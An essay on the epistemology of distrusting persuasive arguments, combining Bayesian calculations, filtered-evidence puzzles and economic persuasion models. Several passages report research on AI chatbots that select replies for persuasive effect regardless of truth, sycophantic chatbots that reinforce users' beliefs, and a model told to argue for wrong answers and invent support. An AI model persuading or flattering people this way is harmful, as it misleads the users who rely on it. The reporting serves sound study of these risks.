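# Rational distrust of compelling arguments under optimized persuasion

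## What it means to distrust an argument one cannot refute

Rational distrust of a compelling argument means giving it less weight than it seems to deserve, or none, because of doubts about its source or one's own ability to judge it. The subject belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, though economists and AI researchers also work on it. It matters most under optimized persuasion, in which a sender chooses a message from many possible ones for its power to convince a particular audience. The receiver must decide what to believe or do in response. A receiver who finds no fault in the message must still judge how strongly the absence of visible faults supports its conclusion.

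Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) is a well-known informal statement of the problem. It begins with a friend in business who complained that he could not hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone who has a valid argument for a conclusion should accept it, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander nodded along, but a few hours later decided that this would be a terrible way to live.

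His reason came from reading pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East, seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he found them devastating, but the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him just as completely, and this continued for several more rounds. He escaped the cycle by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky and all had seemingly insurmountable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood cannot be a folk memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or tsunamis from a meteor strike. At most one of those four accounts is right, so a reader who finds all four practically proven has been wrong at least three times. Alexander could therefore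 see how easily false arguments convinced him without first knowing what had happened in the Bronze Age. He did not want to spend thirty years learning Near Eastern history, so he settled for believing the professors of archaeology. He uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for this policy of declining to update on arguments in a field where one knows that false ones sound as good as true ones.

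Alexander applies the policy narrowly to himself. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on Slate Star Codex, a slightly edited version of the essay, he trusts his own reason in most matters and makes an exception for infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks the average uneducated person should apply it much more widely and reject whatever sounds weird, because politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue that person into anything. He thinks this even though, in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. His model of good practice is the doctor who ignores an exciting new study until many further studies and meta-analyses have supported it.

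Some of Alexander's first readers thought he had given up too early. One of them, posting as celandine13, reported that weird claims are often not that hard to check. She is no biologist, but she can tell a study of 15 subjects from one of 15,000, and she has caught arithmetic errors in a popular author's fitness advice. Another reader recommended testing every argument against reality. Alexander replied that this is the hard part, because studies usually conflict and people can choose which to believe, and because the questions that anyone can easily test attract the fewest cranks. The two positions are closer than they sound, since checking works where the receiver understands what to check, and Alexander's advice is for the other cases. But the advice depends on receivers knowing which fields they can check, and people who overrate their own judgment will get this wrong.

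### Valid, sound and convincing arguments

Taken literally, the friend's rule fails under the textbook definition of validity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. For example, the premises that all toasters are items made of gold and that all items made of gold are time-travel devices validly imply that all toasters are time-travel devices, but nobody should believe that conclusion. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion must also be true.

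The friend presumably meant soundness. But a receiver cannot tell that an argument is sound just by looking at it, since checking a premise about Bronze Age pottery, for example, takes some knowledge of the subject. The receiver can directly observe that the argument is convincing, but that depends on the receiver as much as on the argument. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defines this idea precisely in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), where an argument is "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent significant time with it, finds each step compelling and cannot expose a flaw.

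Many bad arguments are hard to refute. A person who cannot find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 0, or in an ancient paradox purporting to show that nothing moves, can still reasonably reject the conclusion. Fantl thinks the same can hold for contested questions in politics, religion and science, a position that invites the charge of dogmatism. He explains it by asking how surprising it would be for a misleading argument to seem flawless. Someone who knows no Bayesian statistics would very likely find a misleading Bayesian argument flawless, so its seeming flawless is only weak evidence that it is sound. It would be much stronger evidence if a statistician could find nothing wrong with it.

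A person can therefore fail to refute an argument without having reason to accept it. One commenter in the LessWrong thread on Yvain's *Epistemic learned helplessness* (Yvain was Alexander's pen name) wrote that he believes a valid argument once he understands it, but that accepting arguments merely because he cannot counter them would open him to all kinds of manipulation. Conversely, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, so a receiver who catches the sender in a mistake has not shown that the claim is false.

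### Being convinced as evidence

Probability theory gives a way to measure how strongly being convinced of a claim supports that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a credence as a degree of belief, which can be written as a number between 0 and 1, and a prior as the set of credences a person holds before new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by dividing the probability of the observation if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The same encyclopedia's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that the new odds on a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a positive result on a medical test, the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A receiver's sense of conviction works like such a test and also has a false positive rate.

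A reader gives some revisionist theory of the Bronze Age a credence of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and then meets an argument for it that she cannot fault. If she would meet such an argument for 90% of true theories of this kind and 30% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, her odds rise to 3 to 9, and her credence becomes 0.25. But if clever people have produced enough arguments that she would meet one she cannot fault for 90% of the false theories too, the ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 0.10, even though she may have read exactly the same words.

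Alexander has the second case in mind when he calls ignoring the argument "the correct Bayesian action". If false arguments are as convincing as true ones, being convinced by one is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior. The reasoning is right, but his story does not establish the premise. The rival cranks show that false arguments often convince him, but not that they do so as often as true ones. If true arguments convince him even slightly more often, he should update slightly when an argument convinces him. A LessWrong commenter complained that the premise of equal convincingness merely restates one's ignorance of a topic, which study can reduce.

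### Four ways to respond

Distrust can take several forms, and Alexander describes two of them, refusing to hear an argument and hearing it without updating. If someone has a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked completely differently from the mainstream account, he does not want to hear it. If they insist on telling him anyway, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense, and not change his mind at all.

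Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, makes the same distinction. He defines open-mindedness toward an argument as willingness to lower one's confidence if, after working on the argument for some time, one finds its steps compelling and cannot locate a flaw. He holds that a person who knows an argument to be misleading should not be open-minded toward it in this sense, but might still engage with it to persuade the other party, inform an audience or satisfy curiosity. If engaging would do none of these, he recommends staying out of the conversation.

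Not everyone can hear an argument without updating on it. The LessWrong commenter who believes any valid argument he understands said he has no choice in the matter. If someone like that also tends to mistake fluency for understanding, resolving to listen without changing his mind won't protect him. The young Alexander, who was convinced by Velikovsky, then by the rebuttals, then by Velikovsky again, seems to have been such a reader, and for him it was safer not to open the book.

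Discounting is less drastic. The receiver moves their credence, but by less than the argument would warrant if its source were not optimizing. The Bronze Age reader who would go from 0.10 to 0.25 on the word of a disinterested colleague might go only to 0.14 when a paid advocate makes the same argument, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5. Discounting keeps some of the value of a good argument but, unlike flat refusal, requires the receiver to estimate how much to take off.

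The remaining response is to update one's credence without changing one's conduct. Alexander's examples of ideas nobody lives by seem to fit this description. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, on which we may well be living inside a computer simulation; the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of human births that humanity may end fairly soon; and Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against any of them, and has never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. The nearest case is a man he heard of who took up fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet. An observer cannot tell whether people give these conclusions low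 credence, or give them high credence and do not act on it.

Separating credence from action helps against a manipulative sender, who usually wants a payment, a vote or a signature and gains little from a belief that leads to none of these. But there is a limit to how far action can reasonably depart from credence. Caution about arguments does not justify staying in bed when one thinks it 95% likely that the house is on fire. Holding back is easiest to justify when the proposed act is irreversible and waiting does little harm.

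### What optimization adds to ordinary bias

A receiver has reason to be careful even with an ordinarily biased speaker. A salesman or a proud theorist favors one conclusion and leaves out the evidence against it. Chris Hallquist, another of the essay's early commenters, observed that believing one person's argument without further investigation means trusting them both to get the facts right and to leave out nothing relevant. But a biased speaker may say whatever comes to mind first, while a sender who optimizes starts from the conclusion and searches for the message that will convince this particular receiver of it.

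A persuader can literally search for the reply most likely to change a listener's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that tried to persuade British adults on political issues. Some of the chatbots used a separate model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how far a given reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, these chatbots generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points on average in two open-source models. The gain was about 0.6 points in commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much. The selection criterion matters to the listener because the procedure ranked replies by predicted change of belief and gave no extra weight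 to true ones.

People also search for persuasive arguments, but more slowly. The experts who can out-argue Alexander have, as he puts it, spent their lives honing their arguments. A similar effect can occur without anyone intending it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that contrarian positions with weak arguments mostly disappear before the public hears of them, so the ones that reach a reader look strong whether or not they are right.

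Tailoring a message to what the sender knows about the listener had little effect in these experiments, though it has caused widespread concern. Giving the chatbot the listener's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and for some methods demographic details too, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Friends and relatives who have known the listener for years would have far more information to use, so the result doesn't show that their tailoring would also have little effect.

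A persuader who is more skilled than the listener poses a separate problem, because the listener can rely less on spotting a bad step. Alexander assumed such a gap in skill between specialists and himself, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since measured one between AI systems and championship debaters. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, concludes that if highly persuasive systems become common without being reliably truthful, they will undermine the warrant for beliefs that people form through argument. Listeners who cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones would have to give less weight to both.

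### The two errors

A receiver can err by being persuaded of something false or by failing to accept something true. Unless the receiver gets better at telling true claims from false ones, any rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common.

A law student commenting on the repost gave an example of the first. While researching the history of eugenics in American law, he found that nearly everyone involved had very good, very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considers wrong about everything else. Butler wrote no opinion, so he left no refutation. He may have seen the flaw or, as the student allows, just got lucky, but either way he resisted an argument that had persuaded some of the best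 legal minds in the country.

Missing a truth is harder to illustrate because people who do so seldom find out. Alexander concedes that this error matters. He writes that people who never develop learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that "something basic and unquestionable is wrong" and publicize the possibility until more cautious people start to consider it. If everyone followed his advice, society would therefore keep its old mistakes.

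People disagreed from the start about whether trusting arguments too much or too little is the more common error. A commenter called komponisto argued that ordinary people already distrust arguments too much, and that he would gladly accept some extra homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander expected many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who came out ahead. Neither of them had data. A LessWrong commenter added that people with a reputation for being persuadable attract unsavory characters, a harm that a simple count would leave out. How readily people accept arguments therefore affects which arguments they hear, and those who are easily persuaded will hear a worse selection.

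In a passage of his 2013 text that is absent from the repost, Alexander describes reading *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, Gary Taubes's attack on mainstream nutrition science, and being unable to tell which of the two errors he was about to make. The book made a strong case that the medical establishment he relied on could be badly wrong. This terrified him, because he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss the book as another Velikovsky or to stop trusting the establishment. He asked whether, if he did stop, he would then have to read the papers in favor of homeopathy with an open mind.

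## How much a convincing argument proves when its maker chose the conclusion

Probability theory supplies part of the standard that Alexander lacked, provided the receiver can estimate the likelihood ratio of a convincing case from the kind of sender she faces. Suppose she gives a claim a credence of 10%. Honest sources, who look into a question before deciding what to argue, produce a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a convincing case from one of them raises her odds from 1:9 to 6:9, and her credence to 40%. Suppose instead that the case comes from an optimizer, a sender who started from the conclusion. He produces a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so her credence rises only to 10.5%. The optimizer succeeds more often than an honest source with true claims,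 but his advantage is mostly with false ones, where he succeeds nine times as often.

### When the receiver does not know who is optimizing

A receiver seldom knows which kind of sender she faces. If a share *s* of senders are optimizers, she has to average the two kinds, weighted by how common they are:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *s*) × *h*(true) + *s* × *o*(true)] ÷ [(1 − *s*) × *h*(false) + *s* × *o*(false)]

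Here *h* is the rate at which honest sources produce a convincing case, and *o* is the rate for optimizers. With the numbers above, if one sender in ten is an optimizer, the ratio is 0.635/0.18, or about 3.5, and a convincing case raises her credence to 28%. If half are optimizers, the ratio is 1.55 and her credence reaches only 15%.

A convincing argument proves surprisingly less once even 10% of senders are optimizers. Optimizers are so much better at arguing for falsehoods that this 10% produces as many convincing cases for false claims as the honest 90% do. A convincing case should also raise the receiver's estimate of the chance that the sender is an optimizer from 10% to 40%.

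The formula assumes that optimizers are equally common behind true and false claims, but they may be more common behind either. If people with a weak case are the most likely to hire a professional persuader, the persuader's presence is itself evidence against the claim.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the same weighted average to describe a source who may or may not be reliable. It implies that evidence quality and source reliability multiply each other's effect, so strong evidence gains more from a good source than weak evidence does. They tested this on 97 sixth-form students in South Wales, who read short dialogues and rated how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, a man says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, and that he read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular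 email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated fifty experiments in *Science* higher than the separate effects of evidence and source would add up to. So people seem to have some grasp of the principle, at least when an unreliable source is this easy to recognize.

### When a better argument proves less

The calculation so far treats a case as either convincing or not. Some cases are far more convincing than others, but even the best can be weak evidence when some senders are optimizers. Suppose honest sources produce a top-grade case for 2% of true claims and 0.2% of false ones. From an honest source, such a case has a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose optimizers produce one half the time, whether the claim is true or false. If one sender in ten is an optimizer, the ratio for a top-grade case from an unknown sender falls to 0.068/0.0518, or about 1.3.

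Combining these figures with the earlier ones gives the receiver's credence, starting from 10%, after each kind of case:

| What the sender produces | All senders honest | One in ten an optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| No convincing case | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| A convincing case below the top grade | 39.7% | 33.0% |
| A case of the top grade | 52.6% | 12.7% |

When all senders are honest, the most convincing arguments deserve the most belief. If a few senders optimize their arguments to persuade, about 94% of the most convincing arguments come from them, so these arguments are much weaker evidence than merely good ones.

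This reversal depends on honest people rarely reaching the top grade. If they reached it easily whenever they were right, a top-grade case would remain good evidence, but only up to a limit. Even if honest sources always produced one for a true claim and never for a false one, the likelihood ratio would be only 19 if one source in ten were an optimizer, and the receiver's credence would be only 68%. Hahn and colleagues describe the same limit with an example in which a source has a 60% chance of being reliable and the likelihood ratio of the evidence he reports rises to about ten trillion. Belief levels off well before that, because the remaining doubt is about the source and stronger evidence does not remove it.

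Stronger-looking evidence can prove less even when nobody is cheating. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. Using rates from earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They also allow a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the other people in it do not match the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. If one in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

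Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In the line-up model, if 23 witnesses all identified the same suspect, the probability of guilt would be barely above 50%. Someone who hears a dozen arguments for a conclusion and none against it has a similar reason to wonder how those arguments reached her.

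### The clever arguer and the diamond

Persuaders can also mislead without saying anything false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Buyers cannot look inside, but the outside of each box offers some evidence. For example, a box with a diamond is more likely than an empty one to have a blue stamp, and perhaps less likely to be shiny. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Then he lists above it every sign in favor of box B and leaves out every sign in favor of box A.

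The arguer's conclusion is good evidence about which owner bid more. Whether it is also evidence about the diamond depends on why that owner bid more. An owner who can see that the signs favor his box might think an advocate is worth the fee, but an owner who fears his box is empty might want one even more. If the owners cannot read the signs, the conclusion is not evidence about the diamond. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Her conclusion is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led her to write a different probability.

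But the signs on the arguer's sheet are real. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky asks what a buyer should do if she cannot inspect the boxes and must rely on an arguer who has to tell the truth but may leave things out. If she takes each true statement at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes, but if she ignores them all, she loses real information. Yudkowsky answers that she should consider how the arguer chooses what to show, and update on his choice to show her this sign as well as on the sign itself. Evidence that someone has selected in this way is called filtered evidence.

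The same true report can be strong evidence for a claim, strong evidence against it or hardly any evidence at all, depending on how the reporter chose what to report. Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and the probability rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If he reports all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 1/17, or 0.06. A hired advocate for heads might instead name three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. He could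 do that 99.7% of the time with a coin that favors heads and 70% of the time with one that favors tails, so his report should raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.59.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, state that a receiver may safely ignore how a fact was selected and update on its content alone if she is equally likely to be told it in every possible situation in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". In the coin example, 128 of the 1,024 sequences of ten flips have heads in the fourth, sixth and ninth places. A reporter committed to reporting those three flips would make the same statement in all 128, so the condition holds. It fails for a reporter who lists exactly the heads, because he would make that statement in only one of the 128.

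Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely in general, and it fails easily even without an advocate. In a puzzle they analyze, two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, are to be executed, and *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If *a* updated on the content alone, he would think his own chance of execution had dropped from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he heard. That is absurd, because he could have predicted the drop before asking. If the jailer chooses between *b* and *c* with equal probability when both are to die, *a*'s chance stays at 2/3. But if the jailer never names *c* when he can avoid it, *a* can infer from hearing *c* that *b* is safe and that he himself will die.

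The better procedure requires the receiver to consider everything the sender might have said and how likely he was to say each thing, which can be too large a calculation for any real reasoner. She also has to be right about how he selects what to report. Davis points out that if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 10,000 flips will still yield about 100 tails, and by reporting only those, a trusted reporter could convince a perfect Bayesian of the opposite bias without lying. Consulting more reporters helps if only a few select dishonestly, since their reports will differ from everybody else's, but it helps much less if social pressure makes everyone leave out the same facts. Davis therefore argues that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", since people can see it and correct for it.

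Two recent papers describe chatbot users who misjudge how the chatbot chooses what to tell them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis and asks for more evidence. The chatbot generates examples by assuming the hypothesis is true, but she takes them for fair samples of the world and counts them as support for it. This circular update makes her more confident but brings her no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that picks whatever reply will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just expressed, true or not, while she assumes that it is impartial. Both users calculate correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. In these models the chatbot isn't promoting a conclusion of its own, so a user who watched only for an agenda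 would miss the problem.

### A weak case from a strong advocate

An optimizer reveals the most when he fails to make a convincing case. In the top row of the table above, his failure lowers the receiver's credence to about 5%, nearly as far as an honest source's failure does. If she is certain that he is an optimizer, his success raises her credence from 10% to 10.5%, and his failure lowers it from 10% to 5.3%. The large drop and the small rise balance because she expects him to succeed about nine times in ten.

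The same reasoning applies to weak supporting evidence. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose evidence is circumstantial, the jury may become less confident of guilt even though the testimony slightly favors conviction. A prosecutor wants a conviction and would have called a better witness if there were one. Psychologists call this drop in belief the weak evidence effect, and Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, designed a game to find out when it happens. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge answers "longer", and the other if the judge answers "shorter".

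If the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick, that alone is mild evidence for his side. But if it is his longest stick, then for "longer" to be true the other four must average more than 4.75 inches with none exceeding six, which is unlikely. The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then judged a case themselves. After seeing a weak stick, the 485 who expected the strongest one moved away from the contestant's side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the 238 who expected something else stayed at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much thought they gave to the game. In their model, a listener who believes that a speaker always shows his best evidence should count even an eight-inch stick against "longer". But real arguments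 have no set maximum strength, so a listener has to guess how strong the best available argument would have been. A speaker may also anticipate this and hold back his strongest point to seem neutral.

A similar inference works when nobody is trying to persuade, as long as observers see only successes. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine villagers who search a forest for legendary animals and keep their evidence in a museum. Some animals appear there in clear photographs and probably exist. Others do not appear at all, perhaps because nobody looked for them. Bigfoot appears in many blurry photographs and no clear ones. So many blurry photographs suggest that many people went looking, and that much searching should have produced a clear photograph if Bigfoot existed. Bigfoot is therefore less likely to exist than an animal with no photographs,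 and each new blurry picture makes its existence even less likely.

Chikina and Pegden prove that this can happen to published research. In their model, researchers run weak and strong studies of a hypothesis, more of each if the hypothesis interests them, and the public sees only the studies that succeed. A weak success raises an observer's credence in the hypothesis, because true hypotheses succeed more often. But it also shows her that researchers are interested in the hypothesis, which makes the absence of a strong success stronger evidence against it. If she is uncertain enough about the level of interest, the second effect is larger, and every additional weak success should lower her credence. In their example, a weak study detects a true effect 20% of the time and a strong one 90%, with false positive rates of 5% and 1%. Additional weak successes should then lower her credence whenever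 the variance of her estimate of interest is at least 3.7 times its mean.

The result applies to evidence that would be easy to improve. An online survey of 40 people is suspicious because surveying 400 would cost little, whereas a small trial of an invasive operation may be the best that anyone can do. It therefore helps to ask how easily an advocate could have made a better case. A weak case is most suspicious when the advocate is rich and skillful and good evidence is easy to get.

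### Does the source matter once the argument is known?

The argument so far depends heavily on who is speaking, but Yudkowsky has also defended something close to the opposite view. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising assertion about rocks. A listener sensibly judges the geologist's claim 90% probable and the boy's 10%. When he asks for their reasons, both give equally good technical arguments, and their references check out. Yudkowsky thinks the geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

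His explanation is causal. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who encounter those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. For someone who already has the arguments, the expert's belief adds no information about whether the claim is true. Similarly, someone who knows that the sprinkler is running learns nothing more about whether the sidewalk is wet from hearing that sprinklers usually run at night. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

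In the formula for mixed populations, the share of optimizers drops out if the kind of argument the receiver has seen carries the same likelihood ratio from honest sources and optimizers. A mathematical proof is the clearest example. If the receiver can verify every step, no optimizer can convince her with a proof of a falsehood, so it makes no difference who wrote it.

Yudkowsky attaches two conditions. Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises", and the argument must include everything the speaker took into account. Even then, Yudkowsky gives authority some weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and because judging a single step in an argument may take thirty years of experience. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a leading Bayesian, than from himself.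 But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he relied on the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

Optimized persuasion tends to break both conditions. A sender who searches for what convinces a particular listener will favor arguments whose flaws she misses, so her feeling that she has followed every step becomes less reliable. Completeness fails even if she understands the argument perfectly, because a buyer who understands every line on the clever arguer's sheet still learns nothing about the lines he left off.

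The causal picture changes as well, since the sender's aim now helps to determine which argument arrives. The dice example in Yudkowsky's essay fits this better than the sprinkler. The numbers on two dice are unrelated until someone reveals their total, after which a high number on one implies a low number on the other. A convincing argument is like the total, because either the truth of the claim or the skill of the sender could account for it. Learning whether the sender is an optimizer should not change the receiver's credence in the claim before she has heard any argument, but it should change it a lot once she has heard a convincing one. In the example with one optimizer in ten, her credence of 28% should rise to 40% if she finds out that he is honest and fall to 10.5% if she finds out that he is not.

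### Weak evidence, but seldom none

A convincing case from an advocate with ordinary resources is still some evidence for its conclusion, because such advocates often fail to make a convincing case for a falsehood. In the calculations, for example, the advocate for heads raised the probability to 0.59. If ordinary advocates could convince a receiver of anything, that receiver is being persuaded by the wrong things. A convincing case is no evidence if the advocate can argue equally well for either side, or if the receiver has already seen everything he has to show.

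Experiments can measure how much evidence a real persuader's arguments provide. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong, and allowed it to make things up. On questions where the students were unsure, it persuaded them of 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the likelihood ratio was 0.93, so a student who felt convinced had learned essentially nothing about whether the answer was right.

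The model had more trouble persuading students of falsehoods on the first question of each session, which the student had always answered confidently. When it disagreed with the student on that question, it succeeded with 84% of true answers and 57% of false ones. The ratio is about 1.5, enough to raise a credence from 10% to 14%. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but the result makes sense. People who are sure of an answer usually know something about the subject and can check a false argument against what they know. Unsure people, who are the most likely to ask for advice, have less knowledge to check it against.

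Knowledge of the subject also limits how far a receiver may discount an argument. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody filtered it. Someone who is annoyed by an opposing argument has probably followed the dispute for a while and knows the best points on her own side. Her opponent's silence about those points gives her no reason to think there are others she hasn't heard, so the opponent's evidence, like the blue stamp on box B, still counts. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, should be wary.

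She could look for an advocate on the other side. Courts use opposing advocates on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that one of the two will have a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that with two boxes, two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. He is less hopeful about questions with many possible answers, because if there were a third box, neither arguer would have a reason to mention its blue stamp.

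## Game-theoretic models of senders who optimize what the receiver sees

An optimizer's success rates, which the calculations so far treated as fixed, depend on the receiver, because a sender who knows what will convince her can prepare exactly that. Game theorists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Economists have four main models of persuasion, which differ in what keeps the sender from saying whatever suits him: interests he shares with the receiver, a ban on lying, a duty to report the result of a test he designed, or the effort or money it takes to fake a good signal.

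### When talk is free

In a cheap-talk model, the sender knows something the receiver does not and can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender's messages can still be informative, but only coarsely. For example, suppose a builder knows how much a client ought to spend on repairs, an amount equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. She wants to spend that amount, and he wants her to spend $10,000 more. He cannot credibly tell her the exact figure, because if she believed him he would add $10,000 to it, and if she learned to subtract $10,000 he would add more.

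The builder can credibly tell his client whether the job is small (under $30,000) or large. If he says "small", she spends $15,000, the middle of that range, and if he says "large", she spends $65,000. When the right amount is exactly $30,000, he would like her to spend $40,000, which is halfway between the two, so he does not care which word he uses. He prefers "small" for any smaller job and "large" for any larger one, so he tells the truth. His bias prevents him from credibly reporting any finer categories, and if he wanted her to overspend by $25,000 or more, she could learn nothing from him. Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium takes this form, in which the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only the range.

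The client should therefore ignore the precision of the builder's estimates. From a quote of $47,350, she can learn only that the job is large. Even that reduces her typical (root-mean-square) error from about $29,000 to about $18,000, so she would be wrong to ignore him altogether. But complete distrust is also an equilibrium. If she ignores everything he says, he has no reason to make his quotes informative, and her distrust is then justified.

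### When the sender can stay silent but cannot lie

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in 1981 in which the sender, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, must tell the truth but may leave things out. Much commercial persuasion works like this. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace model has a lower lifetime cost, but who may have other charts that he does not show.

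Suppose a seller knows the quality of his product, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and can prove it for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, every seller above 50 will show his proof. The silent sellers then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 will disclose too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, every seller discloses, except perhaps the very worst, and buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Because this suspicion is correct, buyers learn every seller's quality without having to punish anyone or keep a promise.

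Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has proof. If half of all sellers have none, whatever their quality, a silent seller might be one of them. Sellers with proof that their quality is below about 41 can therefore stay silent too, and buyers will value every silent seller's product at about 41. This harms honest sellers who have good products but no proof, and protects dishonest sellers with bad products.

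A sender might also avoid finding out anything unwelcome. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as possible about the sender's claims and so learns everything the sender discovered. But the receiver can learn only what the sender chose to find out, and in the next model the sender has complete control over that.

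### The prosecutor who designs the investigation

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for producing evidence, and the receiver knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but the law requires him to report the full result.

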